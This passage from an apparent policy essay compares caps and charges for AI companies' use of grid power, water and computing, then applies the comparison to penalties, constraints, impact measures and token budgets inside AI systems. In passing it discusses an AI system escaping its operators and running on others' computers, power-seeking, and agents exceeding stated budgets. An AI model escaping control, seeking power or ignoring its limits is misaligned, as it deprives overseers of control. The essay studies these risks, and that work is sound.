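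How well revising the rule works depends on the slopes and on how the rule-setter makes the revisions. Suppose the price of fish stays $10 above expectations, and each year the rule-setter sets the charge equal to the harm that the last tonne did the year before. For the depleted stock, the $84 charge leads to a catch of 26 tonnes a day, the last of which does $124 of harm. The next year's $124 charge stops all fishing. Since the first tonne does only $20 of harm, the charge then falls to $20 and the fleet catches 90 tonnes. Adjusting a cap works much better here. With a cap of 16 tonnes, the next tonne is worth $94, so the rule-setter raises the cap to 18.5 tonnes, where the last tonne does $94 of harm. The following year it lowers the cap to 17.9 tonnes, which is almost ideal. For the plentiful stock, the charge settles down and the cap swings wildly. Smaller corrections, or a good estimate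 of how strongly the fleet responds, would prevent the swings, but a rule-setter facing a new kind of AI acquirer wouldn't have such an estimate at first.

Companies would also anticipate the corrections. A fishing company that knew a large catch would raise next year's charge might catch less this year to keep it low. This matters most when one company takes most of the resource, as SpaceX would in orbit. Weitzman objects in the 1978 paper that a company has little reason to comply with a rule it expects to change soon. Companies also learn their true costs only by investing, and they can't easily undo the investment if the rule changes.

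A cap can work better when companies anticipate changes to it, provided they may save permits. Suppose they discover that a resource is more valuable than the rule-setter thought, and expect a looser cap next year. Saved permits will then be worth less, so companies use them now, and use rises before the rule-setter acts. Under a fixed charge, companies that learn the charge will rise next year hurry to take more this year. Pizer and another economist, Prest, have studied how such expected updates affect the choice between prices and quantities. The cap has this advantage only if companies expect sensible updates. If they expect the next government to loosen the cap for political reasons, they will also take too much now.

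### Acquirers that move faster than the rule

If an AI company's use of a resource doubled every year, it would use 32 times as much after five years, about as long as a climate policy might stay in place. If the charge were too low, the damage could be done before the rule-setter first reviewed it. A fixed cap limits the total until then, although the company may gain much less than it could have.

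Irreversible use is a reason both to prefer a cap and to set it lower. Suppose a company wants to put satellites into a high orbit from which nobody can remove them. The first is worth $100,000 and each further one $1,000 less. The harm per satellite is equally likely to be $20,000 or $80,000, and a year of study will show which. The ideal number is 80 satellites if the harm is low and 20 if it is high. Without the study, the best cap would be 50. If the rule-setter can revise the cap after the study, and a year's delay loses only 5 per cent of the gains, the best cap for the first year is 23. Launching the 23rd satellite at once gains $28,000 on average. Waiting gains about the same, because the company can launch it later if the harm is low and avoid the loss if it is high. For each satellite after the 23rd, waiting gains more than launching at once.

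A charge of $77,000 would also limit the first year to 23 satellites if the rule-setter had judged their value correctly. But if each satellite were worth $10,000 more than expected, the company would launch 33, and the extra ten would stay up whatever the study found. The FCC's deadlines for Starmind, by contrast, encourage SpaceX to launch before anyone knows much about the harm.

When technology improves quickly, keeping a tight cap in place creates a problem that Calero calls an overhang. While the cap holds back research computing, chips keep getting cheaper and outside researchers keep finding better methods. As companies stand to gain more by breaking the cap, it becomes harder to enforce, and if the government lifts it all at once, progress may jump. Calero therefore prefers slowly rising caps over a complete pause that ends on a fixed date. He thinks a pause could still be right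 in some cases, for example if nobody had good advance warning of dangerous capabilities.

Because governments decide slowly, he suggests writing the revisions into the rule. The government could publish a schedule on which the cap rises unless officials intervene, or triggers that tighten it automatically. A trigger could be based on the share of a company's computing that goes to its own research, or on how fast its systems improve on standard tests. If the resource's value differs from what the government expected, a charge that rises with use adjusts without a trigger, since the acquirer pays more as soon as it takes more. But neither that charge nor a trigger that tracks only how much the acquirer takes will adjust when the harm is different from what was expected.

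## Caps and charges already tried on data centres, water and computing power

Texas has capped new data centres and is preparing to charge them for their connections. Singapore began with a cap of zero and has raised it in steps, while a utility in Ohio replaced a cap with a charge. For groundwater, farmers have tried a charge in Colorado and a cap in Kansas. These cases show that both instruments can reduce use, but they are much weaker evidence about which does less damage when the rule-setter has misjudged the value of the resource.

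### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect to the Texas grid and said that none could move forward until it was complete. Companies had asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). About 90 per cent of the new requests came from data centres. In response, the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), suspended its first group study of large power users the same day and stopped letting new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on, according to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

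The order worked as a cap of zero on the new large connections it covered. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large data centres but didn't cover many other projects.

Harm rises steeply when a grid is near its limit, which favours a cap. A connection fee set too low could have allowed more demand than the state's power stations could serve. But nobody had calculated that the best number of new data centres was zero. Abbott chose zero to gain time, and the drawback is mostly delay, since a company can still build a paused data centre later.

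ERCOT used some of that time to sort the queue. In September, it conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and 158 projects, totalling 127.9 gigawatts, in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects from the study, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, or about 61 per cent of the power in the three groups. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." A developer can request power in several places and build in only one, so the queue probably overstated demand from the start.

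Abbott extended the pause on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to halt data centre permits until the audit was complete. The order had no fixed end date, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, although ERCOT's full findings weren't due until 10 December. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended.

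By then Abbott had lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws, as La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports. Companies expecting tighter rules the next year therefore had a reason to get their permits quickly. One of the first permits after the pause went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, though SpaceX might well have wanted it just as soon under any governor.

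Texas is also adding a charge. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) shows that Abbott had already told the commission in June to make data centres pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. In November, the commission's staff proposed a standard contract under which large users would pay for their own connections and owe a minimum bill based on their contracted peak demand. Together, the pause and the charge would form a mixed instrument like those described in the previous section, though nobody seems to have planned it that way.

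### Singapore's cap, from zero upwards

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Data centres used about 7 per cent of the country's electricity in 2020, and the government had little land or low-carbon power to spare. It ended the pause in January 2022 and invited companies to compete for a fixed amount of new capacity. In July 2023, it awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants, chosen partly for their energy efficiency. In 2024, it said it would make at least another 300 megawatts available.

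The government therefore kept a cap and raised it in steps, which limited the damage from setting any one level wrong. It didn't auction the capacity, so it had no price to show how much companies would have paid for another megawatt. Meanwhile, many developers built across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which had very few large data centres before the pause and soon had one of the fastest-growing clusters in the region. The cap limited use in Singapore much more than in the region as a whole.

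### The charge in Ohio

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the data centres around Columbus, replaced a cap with a charge. It stopped signing new data centre contracts in central Ohio in 2023 because requests far exceeded what its lines could carry. In 2025, state regulators approved a special tariff. According to Faivre and Cen, large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A company that contracted for 500 megawatts and used only 200 would pay for 425.

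By AEP Ohio's count, data centre requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13 once the tariff was in place. The drop doesn't measure cancelled projects, because many of the original requests were inquiries that carried no commitment, and some developers may have taken their plans to states without such a tariff. Still, it suggests that a charge can help identify which requests are serious. ERCOT had to find out by sending questions to 465 projects, and 93 per cent had answered by 5 November. Companies have a reason to slant their answers to a questionnaire, but signing a contract for power they don't expect to need would be expensive.

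The tariff charges for the capacity a company reserves and does little to limit how much electricity it uses. A data centre with a 500-megawatt contract pays the same for capacity whether it draws 200 or 425 megawatts on a hot afternoon, though it also pays for the electricity itself. Regulators were trying to keep data centres from raising other customers' bills. Utilities build lines and power stations for the demand they expect. Faivre and Cen explain that if data centres use less than expected, a utility may, with regulators' approval, recover the cost from its other customers, so residents' bills can rise even if their own use stays the same.

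A charge on reserved capacity fits this harm quite well, because each megawatt a company reserves but doesn't use wastes roughly the same amount of money. The harm from drawing too much power at the peak rises much more steeply and needs a separate rule, such as the peak-hour cap suggested in the fourth section.

### What happened to farmers who pump groundwater

Economists have measured the effects of both caps and charges on groundwater. In 2011, farmers in part of Colorado's San Luis Valley began charging themselves $45 per acre-foot (about 1.2 million litres) pumped, and they raised the fee to $75 the following year. Steven Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Responding to a Groundwater Crisis*, compared them with nearby farmers who didn't pay the fee and found that it reduced pumping by about a third.

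Farmers in part of Sheridan County, Kansas, chose to cap each farmer's water use at a total of 55 inches per irrigated acre over the five years from 2013 to 2017. *Adaptation to an Irrigation Water Restriction Imposed Through Local Governance* (Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks, 2018) estimates that the cap reduced water use by 26 per cent compared with similar farms outside the area. Most of the saving came from putting less water on the same crops.

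These percentages don't show that a fee works better than a cap, because a lower fee would have saved less water in Colorado and a cap of 45 inches would have saved more in Kansas. Weitzman's prediction is about which instrument loses less when conditions differ from what the rule-setter expected, and the percentages don't measure that.

Pumping records alone can't show whether a fee or a cap works better in a drought. Suppose a fee and a yearly cap would each lead to 100 units of pumping in a normal year. In a dry year, each unit of water is worth $20 more to farmers. If v is $1 per unit, they would pump 120 units under the fee and 100 under the cap. If d is 25 cents, the ideal is 116 units and the fee is better. If d is $4, the ideal is 104 and the cap is better. The pumping records would be identical in both cases, so a study would also have to measure how fast the harm rises as the aquifer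 falls, and whether a drought also makes the harm worse.

The Colorado result provides evidence about v, which a binding cap can't. Farmers gave up about a third of their water rather than pay the fee, so that water must have been worth less to them than $75 per acre-foot. If the response is roughly proportional, a $10 mistake in the fee would change pumping by about 4 to 7 per cent. That is very different from the response of an acquirer with v near zero. Nobody has published a comparable figure for an AI company's use of electricity or water.

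The Kansas rule limited total use over five years, so farmers could use more water in dry years and less in wet ones. This flexibility was sensible because an aquifer stores water from year to year, which makes the timing of withdrawals within the five years matter much less than the total.

Both groups of farmers helped choose their own rules, which probably made them more willing to comply. Companies subject to a governor's order may behave differently. The data centre cases are even weaker evidence, because the Texas pause has lasted only months and each government chose its policy for local reasons.

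### The American argument over taxing computing power

A Wall Street Journal article on 6 May 2026 brought the idea of a "compute tax", a charge on the processing power behind AI, to a wide audience. In it, the MIT economist Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, called the tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation" (quoted in Albrecht, 2026, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*). The economist Anton Korinek said the idea had become much more mainstream in three months, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026).

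Korinek himself gives a compute tax only limited support. Albrecht quotes him as saying that it "would raise a little bit of money" but make no significant difference. In his work with the economist Lee Lockwood, he compares it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution and is more sympathetic to taxing the AI services that people buy. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world's fiscal crunch* lists his affiliation as Anthropic, one of the companies that a compute tax would affect most.

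Korinek and Lockwood expect the right tax to change over time. *Position* summarises their argument as follows. Taxes on consumption can replace lost taxes on wages as long as humans remain the main consumers. If AI systems later both produce and consume most resources, governments would have to decide how much of the AI capital to take. An AI system that spent its output on more copies of itself would sell little to consumers, so a consumption tax would raise little from it.

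Pascual Restrepo of Yale objects that AI already helps with drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, and asks why anyone would want to make these uses more expensive. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford would start with the existing tax code, under which a company with 1,000 workers pays more in total taxes than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. He thinks fixing this could do more than a new tax on computing.

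Albrecht adds the standard economic argument that governments should tax what people finally buy rather than inputs, because the cost of an input tax spreads through every product made with that input. This is a strong objection to a compute tax meant to raise money, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a charge for harm. Albrecht accepts that the right corrective tax equals the harm one more unit does to others. But he doubts that computing does net harm, since companies also learn from each other's progress, so the right policy might be a subsidy.

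The disagreement is therefore partly about which harm the charge should address. If the harm is strain on the grid, a data centre that designs drugs causes as much of it as one that writes advertisements. Both should pay, and the drug company will do so willingly if its work is worth more than the charge. If the harm is lost jobs, what the computing is used for matters a great deal, so a charge on all computing is poorly targeted.

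In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel point out that the goals of slowing AI and raising money conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use also leaves less to tax. A policymaker who wants only to correct a harm can accept whatever revenue comes in, but most of the politicians involved want the revenue as well.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, partly to offset rising household bills. Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* quotes her as saying that, under the plan, "the bigger the data center, the more they pay". Representative Greg Casar wants a tax on tokens, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, replied that taxing AI would slow it down or send it elsewhere.

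Warren's tax comes closest to the charges discussed in earlier sections, but a flat rate would be no higher when the grid is under most strain. At an illustrative rate of $2 per megawatt-hour, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay about $1.75 million. Shutting down for the 50 hours of greatest strain would save it only $10,000 in tax. A higher rate in those hours would give it a much stronger reason to shut down.

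### Tokens, operations, chips or electricity

A charge works only if someone can count the unit being charged for and that unit rises with the harm. Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes on AI, including taxes on data centre electricity, water, chips and tokens. The table compares the main candidate units and the reserved capacity that AEP Ohio charges for.

| Unit | Who can count it | How a company could pay less | What the charge misses |
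|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The AI provider, with checks by its cloud company | Run models in-house | Training and internal use |
| Computing operations | The cloud company or data centre | Use more efficient models or move the work | Whether the work does any harm |
| Chips | Chipmakers and customs officials | Buy fewer chips and run them harder | How much each chip runs |
| Electricity | The utility, from its meter | Use efficient chips or generate its own power | What the power is for |
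| Reserved capacity | The utility, from the contract | Ask for less | Use below the reserved amount |

*Position* prefers a tax on tokens to a tax on computing operations. It rates both as easy to audit but considers a tax on operations a bigger risk to innovation. The same sentence can be split into different numbers of tokens depending on the model and the language, so *Position* proposes separate rates for families of models and has the cloud company audit each provider's counts. If the audit fails, the cloud company would apply a standard rate based on average use and, as a last resort, inspect the model's inner workings. When the AI provider owns the cloud company, as Google does, the same requirements would apply to the combined firm, but an outside auditor would be needed because the firm would be checking itself.

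The proposed token tax is a percentage of the price. At 10 per cent, the tax on a batch of tokens that sells for $1 is 10 cents. If competition cuts the price to 10 cents, the tax falls to 1 cent, so it would restrain use less and less as AI became cheaper. It would also apply only to sales to final consumers, not to other businesses. Both features make sense for replacing lost tax revenue, but they make the tax a weak tool for limiting how much electricity or water AI uses.

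Albrecht doubts that anyone could define taxable computing. A government would presumably want to tax a chip that trains a language model, but he asks whether the tax should also apply to a chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. A narrow definition would let companies avoid the tax by relabelling their work, and a broad one would cover everything with a processor.

Electricity avoids some of these problems because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen note that separating AI from other uses would still be hard, since a search engine's results can later become training data. But a charge for strain on the grid doesn't need this distinction, because a megawatt adds the same load whatever it powers. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

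Charging for the wrong unit can also make a harm worse. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, thezvi considers Brian Slesinsky's proposal for a small tax on each request to a language model, meant to discourage people from running models in unsupervised loops. If the tax were 1 cent, and a task took a small model 20 requests and a large model one, the tax would add 20 cents to the cost of using the small model and 1 cent to the cost of using the large one. Developers would have more reason to build the most powerful model they can, which thezvi considers the worst possible result. He would tax training runs instead, at a rate that rises with their size.

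### Which rules are easier to police

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001) that governments may choose limits because they are cheaper to enforce than taxes. Weitzman's formula leaves out enforcement costs. If the law bans Sunday trading, a police officer can see whether a shop is open. To tax Sunday sales, the government would have to find out how much the shop had sold.

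The Texas permit halt illustrates both the advantage and its limits. In October, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the state was still approving some construction permits for data centres. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications that staff could review. Outsiders could catch the mistake because any permit was a violation. Under a charge for each permit, they would have needed to know who had paid.

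The advantage mostly disappears when a cap is above zero. From the outside, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts looks the same as one that keeps to a limit of 80. An inspector needs a meter to tell them apart, and once there is a meter, a charge is no harder to enforce than a cap. Texas often lacks even reliable records of water use. In September, Abbott ordered the state's water agency to enforce existing reporting rules and to pursue companies that had failed to report. Until that enforcement works, a cap or charge on data centres' water would have little effect.

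Opponents of a compute tax often warn that it would push data centres abroad. Restrepo and Albrecht both make this argument, as does Ostertag's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) agrees that this is a significant long-term drawback, but replies that data centres take years to move and that some must stay near their users to respond quickly. If so, v is fairly large at first and falls as companies find other sites, so a charge that works well for two years could work badly over ten.

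Singapore's experience suggests that caps push companies away too. This still protects local residents if the harm is to a grid or aquifer, because the harm moves with the company, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a dangerous model that could affect everyone. A token tax collected where people use the model would be harder to avoid by moving, provided that the government could make foreign providers pay.

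Any rule that is stricter on large users gives them a reason to split into smaller sites. ERCOT's halt on switching on new sites applied at 75 megawatts, so a developer could in principle have planned two 70-megawatt sites instead of one of 140. A charge that rises with size has the same problem. Suppose a data centre pays $1 per megawatt-hour on its first 100 megawatts and $3 on the rest. A 200-megawatt site pays $2 on average, but two 100-megawatt sites pay only $1. A flat charge gives nobody a reason to split. To prevent splitting under a size-based rule, the rule-setter has to know who owns each site. The Texas audit asked each project to name its owners and anyone with a controlling interest.

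Calero acknowledges that his proposed yearly limit on each AI company's research computing has the same weakness. Splitting a company has a bigger drawback than splitting a building, because the two halves would lose the benefit of sharing their research. If they shared it secretly, the regulator would have to prove it.

The most serious objection to charges concerns AI systems that become dangerous quickly. Writing when GPT-4 was current, thezvi pointed out that such a system could do its damage before tax authorities noticed an unpaid bill. He also doubted that they could detect a company's use of its own models, or collect tax from a system that had escaped its operators. Tax havens could sell AI services without the tax.

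As with the satellite launches in the fifth section, caps and charges work better when an official can withhold a grid connection or licence until the company complies than when payments or fines are collected after the damage is done. This approach suits training runs better than everyday AI use, since thezvi expects training runs to be much easier to find and monitor. It wouldn't stop an AI system that had escaped and was running on other people's computers, because that system wouldn't apply for a connection or licence.

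## Penalties, constraints and budgets inside an AI system

Even when an AI system is unlicensed, its designer may build in a limit on its resource use, and faces the same choice as a government between a charge and a cap. A penalty works as a charge because it subtracts points from the system's score for each unit of a resource it uses. A constraint works as a cap because the system must keep its total use below a set level while scoring as highly as it can.

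### How training finds the price

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned high scores more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate score, called the cost, which counts whatever the designer wants to restrict, such as collisions or electricity use. The designer sets a limit on the cost, and the system should earn as much reward as it can within that limit.

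A common way to train such a system is to multiply the cost by a number called the multiplier and subtract the result from the reward. The training program raises the multiplier when the cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well enough, the car may drive recklessly and pay the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

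Suppose an AI system runs computing jobs and its designer wants it to use at most 20 units of electricity a day. The first unit is worth 100 points, and each further unit is worth one point less. Training subtracts a penalty, called the multiplier, from the system's score for each unit it uses, so the system stops when the next unit is worth no more than the multiplier. After each round, training raises the multiplier by half the number of units used over the limit.

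| Round | Multiplier | Units used | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 5 |

The multiplier approaches 80 and the system's use approaches 20. The 20th unit is worth about 80 points, so a designer who knew this in advance could have set a fixed penalty of 80 and got the same behaviour. The multiplier is therefore the charge that matches the cap, as in Weitzman's case of full knowledge. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove this match for problems in which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, but add that designers rarely know the right penalty beforehand.

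Sometimes no fixed penalty can hold a system to 60 per cent of a resource. Suppose taking 60 per cent is worth 0.2 points and taking all of it is worth 1 point, so later units are worth more than earlier ones. If the penalty for taking everything is below 1 point, the system takes everything. If it is above 1 point, the system takes nothing. A charge would have the same problem with a satellite network that becomes more valuable with each launch. A penalty that keeps changing can still bring the system to 60 per cent, but only with an extra correction that damps its swings.

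Swings are also likely when the value of extra units falls slowly, as it might for a system that can copy itself. If each further unit in the electricity example were worth only a tenth of a point less than the one before, the same training rule would never settle. The system would eventually use 100 units in one round out of five and none in the other four.

### After training stops

Once the system is in use, training no longer adjusts the multiplier. Suppose each unit of electricity is then worth 20 points more than it was in training. A system that still applies an 80-point penalty to each unit uses 40 units, while a system with a software limit of 20 units uses 20. If each unit is instead worth 20 points less than in training, the system with the penalty uses none, while the limit still allows 20.

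As with fishing, whether the penalty or the limit loses fewer points depends on how the harm changes with each further unit. If every unit does 80 points of harm, the penalty leads to the ideal use whether electricity is worth more or less than expected, and the limit loses 200 points. If the first unit does almost no harm and each further one does 4 points more than the last, the ideal use is 24 units when electricity is worth more than expected and 16 when it is worth less. The limit then loses 40 points and the penalty loses 640.

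A constraint in training isn't always a cap, though. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) uses the standard form, which limits the average cost. Suppose electricity is worth 20 points more than usual on half the training days and 20 points less on the other half. The best way to average 20 units is to use 40 on the good days and none on the bad ones, as an 80-point charge would also produce. If three quarters of the days after training are good, the average rises to 30. A designer who wants a cap has to limit each day separately. Ray and colleagues mention stricter forms, such as a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold.

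Ramirez and colleagues accept that a system can satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it later, but they point out that penalties have the same weakness. Under either method, nothing guarantees that the system's learned behavior will amount to "stop at 20" or "pay 80" in a new situation. Software that counts the units and cuts off the supply doesn't depend on that learned behavior.

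### The case for constraints

Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that researchers should treat constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to make systems safe while they learn. They pointed out that a designer can't calculate before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually leads to safe behaviour doesn't keep the system safe during training. They also thought that a separate rule such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over to new tasks better than a single score that mixes the rule with the task.

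One study tested the idea on simulated robots in 18 environments with obstacles and hazards. Adding a multiplier to a standard training method reduced violations of the limit by about 97 per cent, but the method earned only 24 per cent as much reward as it did without a constraint. The results show that the limits were demanding, but not that constraints beat well-chosen penalties, because the unconstrained systems had no penalty for unsafe behaviour.

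Later experiments compared fixed and adjustable penalty settings. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a fixed setting was rarely desirable, since low values led to frequent violations and high values often stopped the system from learning its task. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one category. They tried 20 fixed penalties, the largest about a million times the smallest, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The multiplier method reached the target at 15 of the 20 rates they tried for updating the multiplier. Its classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. The researchers concede that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty.

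They also argue that limits improve accountability, because anyone can check whether a system met a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty relaxes the rule just as much but can look like routine tuning.

These arguments show that constraints are better than penalties at hitting a target. Weitzman asked whether hitting the target is a good idea when the designer has misjudged what the resource is worth. Ramirez and colleagues write about non-negotiable requirements, and Ray and colleagues about safety levels beyond which further improvement hardly matters. Both papers in effect describe harm that rises very steeply at the limit, and in that case a cap is better anyway. For quantities with no clear threshold, Ramirez and colleagues think a penalty may suit the problem better.

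### Penalties on impact

Because a designer can't list every resource a system might take, some researchers have tried to penalise a system's overall effect on the world. In relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, the system loses points for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. A system that emptied a fishing ground would lose many points, because the fish would be hard to bring back. A related approach requires every mistake to be reversible. Ray and colleagues object that this rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad ones.

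Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, looks at what the system could achieve. The designer chooses some extra goals, which the system doesn't pursue but which serve as a measure. Each action loses points for changing how well the system could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the score for an action is

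reward − λ × (penalty / scale).

The designer fixes λ (lambda), and a larger λ makes the system more cautious. Suppose the system could score 10 on each of two extra goals if it did nothing, and 14 and 9 if it bought a power station. The penalty is the sum of the two changes, 4 + 1 = 5. One natural way to scale the penalty is to divide it by 20, the total the system could score by doing nothing, which gives 0.25. If the purchase earns 1 point of reward, the system will buy the power station when λ is below 4 and won't when λ is above 4.

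The method penalizes gains as well as losses, so it discourages a system from collecting resources that would be useful for almost any goal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), develops this connection. But the penalty is still a charge rather than a cap, so if the power station turned out to be worth 2 points instead of 1, a λ of 5 would no longer prevent the purchase.

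The scale also makes the penalty worse at limiting acquisition, because the penalty for each further gain falls as the system grows, while the harm to everyone else probably rises. Once the system could reach a total of 200 points, the penalty for a change of 5 would be only a tenth as large. A designer could avoid this by fixing the scale at its starting value.

Choosing λ is harder than choosing a charge on fish. A government can try to estimate the harm, in dollars, of catching a tonne of fish, but λ converts changes in hypothetical scores into points of reward, and there is no natural benchmark for that conversion. A cautious designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the system does something useful, but in the power station example nothing changes until λ falls below 4, and then the system buys the whole station.

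### Whether agents keep to a budget

Many companies now use language models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as fixing software, and often give them a token budget. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, separately tested the effects of stating a limit and of enforcing it with software. Their agents had up to ten attempts to repair each short faulty program. The main test used an open model with 30 billion parameters and 136 programs, with four runs per program in each condition. The limit was 1,532 tokens.

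| Condition | Runs that fixed the program | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Limit enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit enforced, plus an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 |

Telling the agent about the limit without enforcing it reduced token use by only 8 per cent. In 121 of those 544 runs, the agent continued until a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens stopped it, at about 26 times the stated limit. Enforcing the limit in software cut token use by 94 per cent. With enforcement in place, also telling the agent about the limit helped no more than adding an irrelevant sentence to its instructions.

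Without the cap, the agents used about 9,500 more tokens per run and repaired an additional 20 per cent of the programs, so each additional repair took about 47,000 tokens. The cap was worthwhile only if a repair was worth less than those tokens cost, so it was probably much too tight for an important program. The experiment covered only short programs and fairly small models, and agents based on stronger models may follow a stated limit better.

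Agents overspend partly because they don't know how much they will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five advanced models working on four kinds of task, including software repair and managing a simulated warehouse. They replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need to spend, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged the task possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found only a weak to moderate correlation between coding agents' forecasts of their token use and their actual use.

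Even these poor forecasts can be useful. Lin and colleagues found that stopping a run when the model classified its task as impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, while reducing the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Their tasks differ from those of Nabi and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a rule that responds to the state of the task seems to waste fewer tokens than a single fixed limit.

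Researchers have also tried giving agents a running balance. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) shows an agent how many tool calls, such as web searches, it has used and how many remain. Wang and Xu (2026) report in *AllocBench* that this made web-search agents more cost-efficient, while a larger budget alone didn't help them. Nabi and colleagues also tried a token countdown and found no benefit. They suggest, as an idea for future testing, that this may be because an agent can count its remaining actions exactly but can't reliably predict its token use. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) tries to train agents to make such predictions. Its agents see their balance after each step and must state how many tokens the next step will use.

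When an agent exceeds its budget and does poorly, the budget may not be the cause. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build cheap tools that could do a language model's work, and 21 runs ended because the agent had used up its token budget. When the researchers repeated these runs without the cut-off, some agents did much better, but many weak results had other causes.

### Whether agents respond to prices

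A charge only works if whoever is acquiring the resource compares it with what the next unit is worth. Wang and Xu tested whether agents consider future use in this way. An agent faced 60 maths problems of eight kinds and could build at most three tools, each able to solve every later problem of one kind. Three kinds came up often and five rarely, so the best plan was to wait until a kind had appeared more than once before building a tool for it. Another version presented the same sequence as a game about collecting coloured balls.

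| Model | Built or kept at first sight, ball game | Built or kept at first sight, writing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 100% |

All four models rationed their budget in the game but spent it almost at once when they had to write real tools. The cap held because software enforced it, but the agents wasted much of the budget. In a further test with Claude Haiku, Wang and Xu put a visible price on each choice. The model adjusted its timing to the price in the game but not when it had to write code. A charge would have little effect on an agent like that, even if the designer had calculated it correctly.

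*PriceBench* (2026) tested 23 models as booking agents and found that 21 were less likely to choose an option as its price rose. The other two, both small models, showed no meaningful response. For ten of the 21, each extra dollar mattered about equally at any price, while for another ten the percentage increase mattered. A $20 charge would therefore deter the first group about equally from a $100 booking and an $800 one, but it would matter about seven times as much to the second group on the cheaper booking. So a designer who measured the effect of a charge on cheap bookings could badly misjudge its effect on expensive ones.

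But these agents were spending a customer's money, so the experiments don't show how an agent would respond to a charge that reduced its own chance of reaching a goal, and that response determines v.

### Whether agents take more than they need

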